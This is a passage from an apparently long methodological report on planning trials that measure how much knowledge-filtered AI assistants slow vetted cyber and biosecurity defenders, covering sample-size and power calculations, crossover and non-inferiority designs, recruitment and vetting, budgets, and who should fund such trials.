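If each person does one task, σ² is 0.36, the sum of the variance between people (0.18) and the variance between one person's tasks (0.18), and the trial needs about 171 people per arm. With eight tasks each, averaging reduces the task variance to 0.18/8, so σ² falls to 0.2025 and the trial needs about 96 people per arm. Further tasks help little because they don't reduce the variance between people. Even with a thousand tasks each, the trial would need about 85 people per arm.

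Many trials of AI assistance are smaller than this. Paskov and colleagues found a median size of about 55 people per arm. If each person does one task and the variances are the same, a trial of that size has 80% power only if filtering makes work take at least 38% longer.

The same formula works for completeness scores. To detect a loss of 6 points when scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 175 people per arm with one report each.

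### Which effect to plan for

To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation and call the result d. If each participant does one task, a 20% delay gives a d of 0.182/0.6, or about 0.3. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no better benchmark.

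That may be optimistic for a defender trial. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, report that teaching methods typically show effects of 0.7 to 1.0 when compared with no teaching, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when compared with another active method. A defender trial also compares two working tools. With a d of 0.2, it needs 393 people per arm if each person does one task.

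Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilots to estimate how much results vary and how many people drop out, but not the size of the effect, because an estimate from a dozen people is too unstable. Published effects are often overestimates, because small studies tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the result. It is better to ask employers what delay would change their choice of assistant, and choose a sample large enough to detect that delay.

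Researchers can reduce the required sample size by measuring everyone's speed before assignment. If each participant first did one extra task with the same ordinary tools, their speed on it would account for about 44% of the variation in later eight-task averages, given the variances above. Adjusting for this speed would cut the requirement from 96 to 54 people per arm.

### Letting each defender use both assistants

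In a crossover design, the analysis uses the difference between each person's average with one assistant and her average with the other. A fast worker is fast with both, so her general speed cancels out. If she does four tasks with each assistant, each of her averages has a task-to-task variance of 0.18/4, and the difference between them has twice that, or 0.09. There is only one group of people, so the 2 at the front of the formula disappears:

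people in all = 0.09 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.182².

The crossover needs about 22 people in total, whereas a parallel trial with the same eight tasks per person needs 192. METR's first trial of software developers also randomized tasks within each person, which gave it a similar advantage.

The figure of 22 assumes that filtering slows everyone by the same percentage, which is unlikely. One virologist may already know the missing facts while her colleague depends on the assistant for them. If the effect itself has a variance of 0.04 between people, about two-thirds of participants would fall somewhere between finishing 2% sooner and taking 47% longer. The variance of the differences rises to 0.13 and the trial needs about 31 people. (These are normal approximations. In samples this small, an exact calculation adds about two people.)

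Crossovers may also make recruitment easier. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* notes that the chance of getting only a placebo puts off many patients, whereas everyone in a crossover receives the active treatment. Similarly, every defender in a crossover would use the full-knowledge assistant.

The main statistical danger is carry-over, in which the first condition affects results in the second. Suppose a set of tasks takes 60 minutes with the full-knowledge assistant and 72 with the filtered one. Half the defenders use the full-knowledge assistant first and learn something from it that saves them 6 minutes later, so their filtered session takes 66 minutes. The other half use the filtered assistant first, and take 72 minutes and then 60. The measured delay therefore averages 9 minutes instead of 12.

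Drug trials often handle carry-over with a washout period, in which the first drug leaves the body, but defenders will not forget what they have learned. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* advises designing trials to avoid carry-over where possible, because correcting for it afterwards requires extra assumptions. Using tasks that depend on different facts avoids carry-over of knowledge.

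That precaution does not stop habits from carrying over. A defender whom the filtered assistant misled in the morning may check everything the other assistant tells her in the afternoon. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that the usual crossover analysis assumes the difference between treatments is the same in both periods. Researchers can avoid carry-over by comparing only the first sessions, but the trial then becomes a parallel one, which would need more than 100 people per arm with four tasks each. A crossover with 31 people therefore has little chance of detecting carry-over or correcting for it.

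The crossover is still probably the better choice, because vetted defenders are scarce and it needs far fewer of them. A parallel trial with a task before assignment is safer if a pilot shows that people change how they work after using the first assistant, or that they can easily tell the two assistants apart.

### Why more participants cannot replace more tasks

All these calculations treat the tasks as fixed. They show how many people researchers need to measure the average loss on those eight tasks, but users of the results will want to know the average loss across defensive work in general. A different set of eight tasks would have given a different average.

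Suppose the effect of filtering varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible when some tasks need the removed knowledge and others do not. Even with unlimited participants, the average of eight task effects would then have a standard error of 0.2/√8, or 0.071. The true effect of 0.182 is 2.58 standard errors from zero, only 0.62 beyond the 1.96 needed for significance, so power is about 73%. It is nearer 60% if the analysis also allows for estimating the variation between tasks from only eight tasks.

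The table shows the approximate power of a crossover trial in which each participant does eight tasks, four with each assistant, drawn evenly from a shared pool. The calculations use the same variances as above, including the variance in the effect between people.

| Participants | 8 tasks in the pool | 16 tasks | 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 48% | 61% | 70% |
| 60 | 58% | 76% | 88% |
| 120 | 65% | 86% | 97% |
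| Unlimited | 73% | 95% | over 99% |

The 31-person trial seemed to have 80% power, but it has only 48% if its result is meant to apply beyond its eight tasks. A trial with 60 people and 16 tasks would have slightly more power than one with eight tasks and an unlimited number of people. Each participant would still do eight tasks, but experts would have to write and check twice as many.

To account for both kinds of variation, researchers can use a mixed-effects model. Let F be 1 when the participant has the filtered assistant and 0 otherwise. Then

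log time = average + person's speed + task's difficulty + F × (average loss + person's extra loss + task's extra loss) + leftover variation.

The model estimates the average loss and how much each of the other parts varies. A simpler analysis that treated the 248 results from 31 people as if they came from 248 people would usually make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that standard power formulas do not cover this situation. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 words. Defenders can't do 40 investigations each, so the recommendation doesn't transfer directly, but psychologists' experience is still useful. *Internet-based language production research with overt articulation* describes an online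 study that was supposed to have 80% power with 36 participants. When the researchers later simulated its power with a model that let the effect differ between items, even 96 participants gave only 72% power for one task and 60% for another. The original plan had also relied on laboratory results, so differences between items may not explain the whole shortfall.

Researchers should estimate a defender trial's power by simulation too. They would write a program that generates simulated results for the planned people and tasks, analyzes them with the planned model, and repeats this a few thousand times. The power is the share of simulated trials in which the analysis detects the effect. Researchers can then see how the power changes if the assumed variances are wrong.

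Testing whether something changes the loss from filtering takes far more data than measuring the loss itself. To find out whether web search reduces the loss, researchers have to compare the loss with search to the loss without it. This comparison combines four averages instead of two, and each average comes from a quarter of the participants instead of half, so the variance is four times as large. Detecting a difference between the losses as big as the loss itself therefore takes about four times as many people, and *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same factor. The parallel trial with eight tasks per person would grow from 192 people to about 770. The same problem arises in testing whether senior defenders lose less than junior ones.

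### How Active Site's trial lost its power

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* based its sample size on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Active Site expected 18.8% of novices with only the internet and 40.4% of those with AI to complete the core laboratory sequence. These figures came from simulations that combined assumed success rates for each of the three tasks. Active Site needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power with a one-sided 5% test, and it enrolled 153 in total.

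Only 6.6% of the internet arm and 5.2% of the AI arm succeeded. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Active Site calculated afterwards that, at the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise in success from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Detecting the smaller effect with the planned 90% power would have required roughly 440 people per arm.

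Naqvi and colleagues warn that power calculations made after a trial add nothing to its p-value, but this criticism applies to calculations that use the effect the trial found. Active Site instead calculated its trial's power to detect a useful effect, so the 36% is informative. With power that low, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI did not double the odds of success.

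A defender trial needs an informative outcome measure as well as enough participants. Nine successes among 153 people provide very little information, which is another reason to prefer a graded score to a pass-or-fail outcome. A larger pilot would also have helped, because pilot testing made the laboratory tasks look easier than they were.

### The case for description

Based on their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail what participants do at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, and treat observations of how people use AI as equal in importance to quantitative data. They also think a single test of whether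 uplift occurred addresses the wrong question, because nobody currently uses these studies to make a yes-or-no decision.

The researchers learned things from observation that a statistical test would have missed. In early sessions, for example, an assistant kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In a defender trial, watching someone accept a false explanation of a virus sequence could likewise suggest a remedy that an average would not.

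Variation between people is a reason to use statistics, because random assignment and standard errors exist to deal with it. Readers cannot tell from description alone which differences to believe. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the Los Alamos task, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT had completed the task, compared with three without it, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance half the time.

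A developer choosing whether to offer vetted defenders a full-knowledge assistant faces something close to a yes-or-no decision, and needs an estimate of the loss from filtering with a range of uncertainty. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal. Their rule of thumb sets the size of the AI group by how readily an attacker gives up. If an attacker has a 1% chance of quitting after a failure, the study should have at least 100 people. This rule has no obvious equivalent for professionals whose job is to finish the work. A defender trial can formally test one primary outcome and use the logs to explain the result.

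### When the trial finds no difference

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that filtering is harmless. Suppose the 31-person crossover finds that work takes 8% longer with the filtered assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5% to 23%. This result is not significant, but it is compatible with a delay larger than the 20% the trial was designed to detect. An even smaller trial would be more likely to find no significant difference, so a developer could get a reassuring result by recruiting too few people.

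To show that a loss is acceptably small, researchers need a non-inferiority test. They set a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. With a margin of 10%, the possible results are as follows.

| 95% confidence interval for the extra time | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4% to 6% | Any loss is acceptably small |
| 2% to 8% | There is a real loss, but it is acceptably small |
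| −5% to 23% | The trial cannot tell |
| 13% to 30% | The loss is too large |

Ruling out a small loss takes more people than detecting a large one. A 10% margin is 0.095 on the log scale, about half the 0.182 used before, so the last crossover would need about 113 people instead of 31, even if filtering caused no delay. If filtering caused a 5% delay, which is acceptable but closer to the margin, the trial would need about 470 people to show that the delay was below 10%. If effects still varied between tasks by 0.2, researchers would also need at least 35 tasks, however many people took part.

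Statistics can't supply the margin, which depends on a judgment about defenders' work. Ten percent of a 40-hour week is four hours, which a hospital might consider too much. For rare but critical mistakes, a tolerable margin may be too small to test. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% in the share of dangerous DNA orders that reviewers wrongly approve takes only about 73 reviewers per arm, each judging one such order. But showing that filtering raises a 5% error rate by no more than 2 percentage points would take almost 1,900 reviewers per arm, more than a trial could realistically recruit.

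Researchers who mainly want to know how large the loss is, rather than whether it exists, can instead choose the sample size by the width of the confidence interval, as Naqvi and colleagues recommend. The crossover would need about 200 people to estimate the average time ratio to within about 5% in either direction.

### How much evidence to demand

Trials usually use a 5% significance level and 80% power. This allows a 20% risk of missing a real effect but only a 5% risk of a false alarm, which treats false alarms as about four times as serious. Two recent papers on AI trials reject this convention, for opposite reasons.

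*Principles and Guidelines* advises a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. The field is young, researchers can make many choices in designing and analyzing a study, and an early false finding may set a bad precedent. Lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the critical z-value from 1.96 to 2.81, so a trial needs about 70% more people for the same power.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, keep the 5% significance level but call for at least 95% power, because they are writing about misuse, where missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. This requires about 66% more people than 80% power does. The table applies both power levels to the designs in this section and leaves out variation between tasks.

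| Design | 5% level, 80% power | 5% level, 95% power | 0.5% level, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, one task each | 171 per arm | 282 per arm | 289 per arm |
| Parallel, eight tasks each | 96 per arm | 159 per arm | 163 per arm |
| Crossover, same effect on everyone | 22 in all | 36 in all | 37 in all |
| Crossover, effect varies between people | 31 in all | 51 in all | 53 in all |
| The same crossover with a 10% margin | 113 in all | 186 in all | 191 in all |

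Neither argument fits a defender trial perfectly, because both mistakes could endanger the public. A false alarm might lead a developer to leave dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can use, and a missed loss could leave outbreak analysts with a tool that misleads them. Researchers can meet both standards if they can recruit about 78 people for the crossover with varying effects. Otherwise, they should report the estimate, its confidence interval and the exact p-value so that readers who weigh the two mistakes differently can judge for themselves.

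### Dropout and broken rules

Some participants will leave early, so researchers who expect a fraction q to drop out should recruit the required number divided by 1 − q. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants, or 16%, left early or attended too few sessions. At that rate, researchers running a crossover trial that needs 31 people should recruit 37.

Recruiting extra participants replaces the information lost to dropout but does not remove bias. If defenders with the filtered assistant leave because they are stuck, the results from those who remain will make filtering look less harmful than it is. Researchers should report dropout by arm and check whether the conclusion still holds if they assume that the missing participants would have done badly.

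The main analysis should keep everyone in the arm to which they were assigned, including people who broke the rules. Active Site did this and counted people who left as not having finished. In its separate analysis of the 128 participants with good attendance, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. Among everyone assigned, the gap was smaller and not significant. Comparing only those who stayed gives up some of the protection of random assignment, because the assistant may have influenced who kept coming.

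In a defender trial, the assigned-arm analysis measures the effect of giving people a filtered assistant, even if some of them secretly use another. Suppose this analysis finds an average delay of 9 minutes, but a quarter of the filtered arm got the missing facts from a commercial chatbot. If those people lost no time, the average delay for the rest was 9/0.75, or 12 minutes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends such an estimate as a check on the assigned-arm estimate.

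Checking the result among participants who followed the rules is especially important in a non-inferiority trial, where similar results in the two arms count as success. Rule-breaking makes the arms more alike, so a badly supervised trial could make filtering look harmless only because participants got around it. Researchers should claim non-inferiority only if the conclusion also holds for these rule-following participants.

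### Several outcomes and a fixed plan

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for testing several outcomes, divides the significance level by the number of tests. If completeness, time and wrong conclusions were treated as three equal outcomes, each would be tested at the 1.67% level instead of 5%, and the crossover trial would need 41 people instead of 31.

Researchers disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. Active Site made no adjustment across its individual laboratory tasks, reasoning that each measured a separate skill. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real dangers, and suggest reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. A defender trial can avoid most of this dispute by having one primary outcome, testing it at the full significance level, and presenting the other outcomes as supporting evidence with both sets of p-values.

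These rules work only if researchers commit to them before seeing the results. In a preregistration, they publish a dated plan that fixes the primary outcome, the margin, the sample size, the statistical model and the treatment of missing data. They can still change the plan for good reason. Active Site, for example, registered a test that relies on a reasonable number of successes in each arm. There were very few, so it switched to Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts, and recorded the change before anyone on the analysis team knew which participants had used AI.

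A public plan for a defender trial could reveal sensitive tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes host a secure register, with restricted access and independent review of the methods before data collection begins. The statistical plan contains nothing hazardous, so researchers could publish it in full and deposit only the tasks and grading checklists in the register.

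## Recruitment, running time and cost

Defender trials need professionals who are scarce and busy, and someone has to verify their identities before they use an assistant with hazardous knowledge. Each month spent recruiting and verifying them raises the cost and makes the results more out of date by the time they are available.

### Where to find vetted defenders

AI companies have already vetted many of the people a cybersecurity trial would need. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals who pass a check get looser safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also gives selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos models. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the project started with about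 50 partners. If one in ten of the 200 released two people each, a trial would have 40 participants.

The pool in biology is probably smaller. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces access to the company's GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners, who would be natural recruits. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the Active Site trial, and a survey takes far less time than a trial. To recruit enough participants, researchers would probably have to approach public health agencies and laboratories in several countries.

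Professional bodies and incident response teams can reach defenders outside these programs. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, found ten security professionals through referrals, online communities and professional organizations. (Penetration testers break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.)

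Most people invited to a trial will not take part. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), the freelance marketplace Upwork invited 2,138 software developers, of whom 542 answered and 189 took part. Gupta and colleagues recruited a similarly small share of the people they invited. At rates of 8% or 9%, a trial with 40 defenders would need roughly 500 invitations. Recruitment could also be slow. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) advertised for nearly three months to recruit 49 developers, even though it did not require any security knowledge.

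### Checking identity and need

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is one example of a check. Individuals who apply for the basic level, Defense Access, describe their security work, need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations add their legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Testing firms that want help with offensive work need stronger proof, such as an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

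A trial could accept a developer's approval of a participant as proof of identity and ask a supervisor to confirm that the participant does defensive work. The trial would still need the developer's permission. Except for independent vulnerability research, Anthropic by default lets approved users work only on their own organization's systems, so simulated cases from an outside team may not qualify.

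Many studies vet participants less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues relied on a questionnaire about education, certifications and published discoveries. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), an experiment with a cyber defense game, only required workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to report that they had a job in software or IT. That is reasonable for a harmless game, but researchers who give people a full-knowledge assistant need to know who they are.

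### How volunteers may differ from the workforce

Members of trusted-access programs are unlikely to be typical defenders, because they or their employers had time to apply and expected AI to be useful. METR missed some of the developers keenest on AI. A defender trial could instead miss the sceptics, who have little reason to spend 20 hours with an assistant. If sceptics check answers more carefully, the trial would overstate how often filtered assistants mislead defenders as a whole.

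Students are easier to recruit but differ even more from working professionals. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of security training, selected 25 of more than 60 student applicants because they resembled entry-level analysts. Researchers could pilot a defender trial with such a group, but students have little of the experience that lets a professional notice a wrong answer.

Researchers can partly correct for an unusual sample if they know how it differs from the workforce. Suppose filtering lowers completeness scores by 4 points among defenders at large organizations and by 10 points among those at small ones. If 80% of participants come from large organizations, the trial's average loss is 5.2 points. If 30% of defenders work at large organizations, the average loss across the workforce is 8.2 points. This correction requires enough participants from small organizations to estimate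 the loss among them, so researchers should reserve places for them.

### Employers and training

Staff need their employer's agreement to take part during working hours. A manager may then send whoever is least busy, or the best analyst on the team. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking for a list of willing staff and drawing names at random. Employers should not see individual scores, because a participant misled by a filtered assistant could look incompetent. The agreement with the employer should settle who receives the payment, since some public employees are not allowed to accept outside pay.

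Participants will differ in how well they use AI. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they test recruits' skill, balance it between arms, train everyone beforehand or adjust for it in the analysis. Training should come before random assignment, because people who quit before they are assigned to an arm cannot bias the comparison.

Even after Active Site's four hours of training, participants' use of AI varied widely. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Heavy users were not significantly more successful at cell culture than light users, so more practice would not necessarily have closed the gap. A defender trial could end its training with a practice case on ordinary tools. This would also measure each person's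 speed, which would reduce the required sample size.

### Keeping other AI tools out

Rules alone do not stop participants from using AI tools they were not assigned. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* compared developers using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers excluded 7 people who used AI when they were not supposed to, and another 23 who had been assigned a version of Gemini but used a different tool or none. These 30 people were 16% of the 189 participants. The group of 23 is more worrying for a defender trial, in which everyone has an assistant and may be tempted to use a better one. In Active Site's supervised laboratory, by comparison, about 5% of the internet arm admitted using AI.

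It is better to prevent rule-breaking than to exclude people afterwards, as this study did. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about several methods:

- lending participants restricted laptops and blocking AI websites on the network
- monitoring what participants use
- recruiting from many different places so that participants rarely know each other
- rewarding people for following the rules instead of relying only on catching them

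Active Site lent participants laptops and phones, recorded which programs and websites they used, and banned them from studying the tasks at home. A defender trial could use most of these measures in supervised sessions lasting a few hours. It could not stop professionals from thinking about their field between sessions, so each case should start and finish in one sitting.

Paskov and colleagues point out that incentives can make a study more realistic but can also tempt participants to break its rules. Researchers who pay bonuses for accurate reports should therefore pay them only for work done on monitored laptops.

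Participants may also learn from each other. If two analysts at the same hospital take part, one could discover an important fact with the full-knowledge assistant and tell the other, who has the filtered one. Inviting only one or two people per employer reduces this risk but requires negotiating more agreements.

### What experts charge

Researchers have paid skilled participants very different rates. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) hired computer scientists who had PhDs or were studying for them, and also paid for 90-minute screening interviews. Bono and colleagues paid their freelance administrators a small fee, plus a bonus for the top 30% in speed and accuracy.

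| Study | Participants | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Reasoning* | People reporting jobs in software or IT | About $23 to $48 an hour |
| *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* | Computer scientists with or near a PhD | $30 to $40 an hour |
| Bono and colleagues | Freelance administrators | $15 for up to 1.5 hours; bonuses of $55 to $85 |
| METR | Experienced open-source developers | $150 an hour, later $50 |
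| Lin and colleagues | Security professionals | $2,000 for at least 10 hours |

Lin and colleagues paid the equivalent of at most $200 an hour. That is generous compared with the $60 an hour they give as the ordinary cost of a professional penetration tester. But a defender trial probably needs to pay generously, because it asks people to fit extra work around a demanding job.

### What Active Site's trial cost

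METR has published a retrospective by a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, and took four people's full attention for more than a year. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the cost per hour of participation was about $84, including the laboratory and staff.

The retrospective compares the trial's cost with that of two sets of biology test questions for AI models. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, so the cost of a trial with people is within the normal range for this field. The comparison is slightly unfair to the question sets, because researchers can rerun them on every new model. METR replies that much of the question sets' value came from showing that models were worse than experts, and models now overtake experts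 on most such tests within months.

METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who are good at operations, a bigger obstacle than money. Staff have to pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants, keep the study running for weeks, and then search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. The writer hopes Active Site will expand and mentions that it is hiring, so this view is not fully impartial, but the budget below supports it.

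### An illustrative budget

This budget is for a crossover trial in which 40 experts each complete eight tasks. The quantities and prices are assumptions, except for the $200 rate, which is based on what Lin and colleagues paid.

| Item | Calculation | Cost | Grows with the number of participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts × 20 hours × $200 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Grading | 320 reports × 2 graders × 0.5 hours × $200 | $64,000 | Yes |
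| Staff | 4 people × 1 year × $200,000 | $800,000 | Only slightly |
| Total without the models | | $1,024,000 | |
| Matched models | Supplied by a developer | Unknown | No |

The 20 hours allow two hours for each task and four hours in total for training, questionnaires and debriefing. Forty people is slightly more than the crossover design needs after allowing for dropouts, if the result only has to apply to the eight tasks in the trial. The staff cost includes taxes and office space. The budget leaves out laptops, secure computing and a third person to settle disagreements between the two graders.

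The matched models are a separate item because a research group cannot buy them, and training a second frontier model could cost far more than everything else in the table. If a developer already had both versions, supplying them for 800 hours of use would cost little.

Each additional participant adds $5,600, made up of $4,000 in pay and $1,600 in grading. With the same staff, the 113-person crossover trial designed to show that any delay is below 10% would cost about $1.4 million. The 192-person parallel trial would cost about $1.9 million, the same as Active Site's trial.

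Staff account for 78% of the total cost, so hiring cheaper participants saves little. Replacing the experts with $35-an-hour freelancers would cut the budget by $132,000, or 13%, but the trial would no longer study defenders. The team costs about $67,000 a month, so three extra months of recruiting would add $200,000. Doubling the participants' pay would cost $160,000, so it would save money if it prevented that delay.

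Adding tasks is also better value than adding people. If an expert needs 20 hours to write and check a task, each task costs $4,000. For a 60-person crossover, going from 8 tasks to 16 would cost $32,000 and raise approximate power from 58% to 76%. Recruiting another 60 people instead would cost $336,000 and raise power only to 65%.

Grading can be expensive in larger trials. Gupta and colleagues had 67 experts grade about 700 attack plans, which took at least 2,800 ratings. They call this reliance on experts a significant cost and suggest having AI produce first scores for people to check.

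Whether the trial is worth $1 million depends on how many people its result could help. At $60 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, 1% of a defender's working time is worth $1,080. The trial would pay for itself in a year if it led a developer to make changes that gave about 950 defenders back 1% of their working time. This estimate excludes the value of catching outbreaks or intrusions sooner and the cost of safely giving defenders the withheld knowledge.

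### Results that age

AI companies release models faster than researchers finish trials. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, according to METR's retrospective, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Anthropic's verification program covered Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, then moved to Opus 5.5 in October 2026. By the end of a year-long trial that started with Opus 4.7, few defenders would still be using the model tested.

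The results of a defender trial may go out of date more slowly than those of an uplift trial, because a defender trial compares two versions of the same model and general improvements help both. The gap between them could still widen if larger models learn more from the material that a filter removes, or narrow if assistants get better at finding missing facts on the web. Other findings should last longer, such as how many hours defenders spend on tasks that need the removed knowledge and how often they check a confident answer.

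METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from the quick tests before each release. It also suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. The proposal assumes that companies can reverse their decisions after a release. They can tighten safeguards on a model they host, but they cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded. If a developer released an open-weight model with its hazardous knowledge intact, a trial six months later could show that filtering would have hardly hindered defenders, but the developer could no longer filter the copies already downloaded.

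Two trials a year would be affordable only if most of the preparation carried over. For the same four people to run both, they would need participants they had already vetted and tasks they could reuse. The second trial would then add only $224,000 for participants and grading, bringing the yearly cost to $1.25 million.

A standing panel of defenders would save months of recruiting and vetting. But members would get unusually good at spotting what an assistant lacks, and those who found the work frustrating would leave. Replacing a third of the panel before each trial would limit both problems, and comparing new members with old ones would show how much experience of earlier trials affected the results.

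Reusable tasks have a similar drawback, because panel members cannot repeat a case they have solved. A library of 32 tasks would give each member eight new tasks in each of four successive trials, enough for two years, and would cost $128,000 at the price above. Organizations could share the library to spread the cost. The developer would have to promise not to train on the conversations, since they could expose later models to the cases. Comparing results between years would still be difficult, because defenders also get better at using AI.

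A small pilot could show whether the full trial is worth its price. With ten experts and three months of staff time, it would cost about $256,000, and much of the work would be useful later. However, it would be too small to measure the loss from filtering. Under the variances assumed earlier, if ten people in a crossover took 20% longer with the filtered assistant, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% faster to 55% slower.

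The pilot could still reveal reasons not to run a full trial. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should ask both assistants for the facts the tasks require, allowing web search where defenders would have it. If both supply nearly all of those facts, a full trial would probably find little difference between them. If supervisors report that tasks needing the removed knowledge take up 1% of working hours, defenders would lose only 0.5% of their time even if those tasks took 50% longer. A larger trial would then be worthwhile mainly for rare tasks where a mistake is dangerous. The pilot might also show that too few defenders are willing to take part.

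### Who should fund and run the trial

A developer has to supply the assistants, but it has an interest in the result. A company that filters its models would prefer to find that defenders lose little, while one that offers defenders special access would benefit from evidence that they need it. Some developers have both interests, so we can't always predict which result they would prefer.

AI companies are offering defenders credits worth much more than a trial's budget. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reports an offer of $1 billion in AI credits to cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. These programs may do a lot of good, but the companies running them are not neutral judges of how much defenders need advanced models. Security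 vendors are not neutral either when they test their own products, as Microsoft did.

A developer can still run a useful trial. Amazon staff worked with the consultancy Nemesys Insights on the study by Gupta and colleagues, and reported an unwelcome result for radiological weapons. They had set the criteria in advance, and the graders did not know which plans people had written with AI. But readers cannot know how many unwelcome results other companies have left unpublished.

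Active Site's funding arrangement is closer to what a defender trial needs. The non-profit Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, paid for the trial. The funders could comment on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies also helped with design and operations. One weakness is that Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. In a defender trial, the people who check a report for dangerous details should have no connection to its funders.

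Government institutes could also run the trial, as METR suggests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. But these institutes depend on companies' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the two companies would not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models for testing. A defender trial would require more cooperation than ordinary testing, because the company would also have to provide a second version of its model.

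The best arrangement is probably for several developers, governments and charities to pay into a common fund, and for an independent group to run the trial. Paskov and colleagues think public and philanthropic funders are especially well placed to support work that no single organization has a reason to pay for. The developer would supply both assistants under a contract that fixes their versions and lets the researchers publish whatever they find. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure publishing rights, but researchers who depend on a company for its models may have little power to insist on them. The researchers should therefore agree on these terms before they recruit anyone, while they can still withdraw without losing much.
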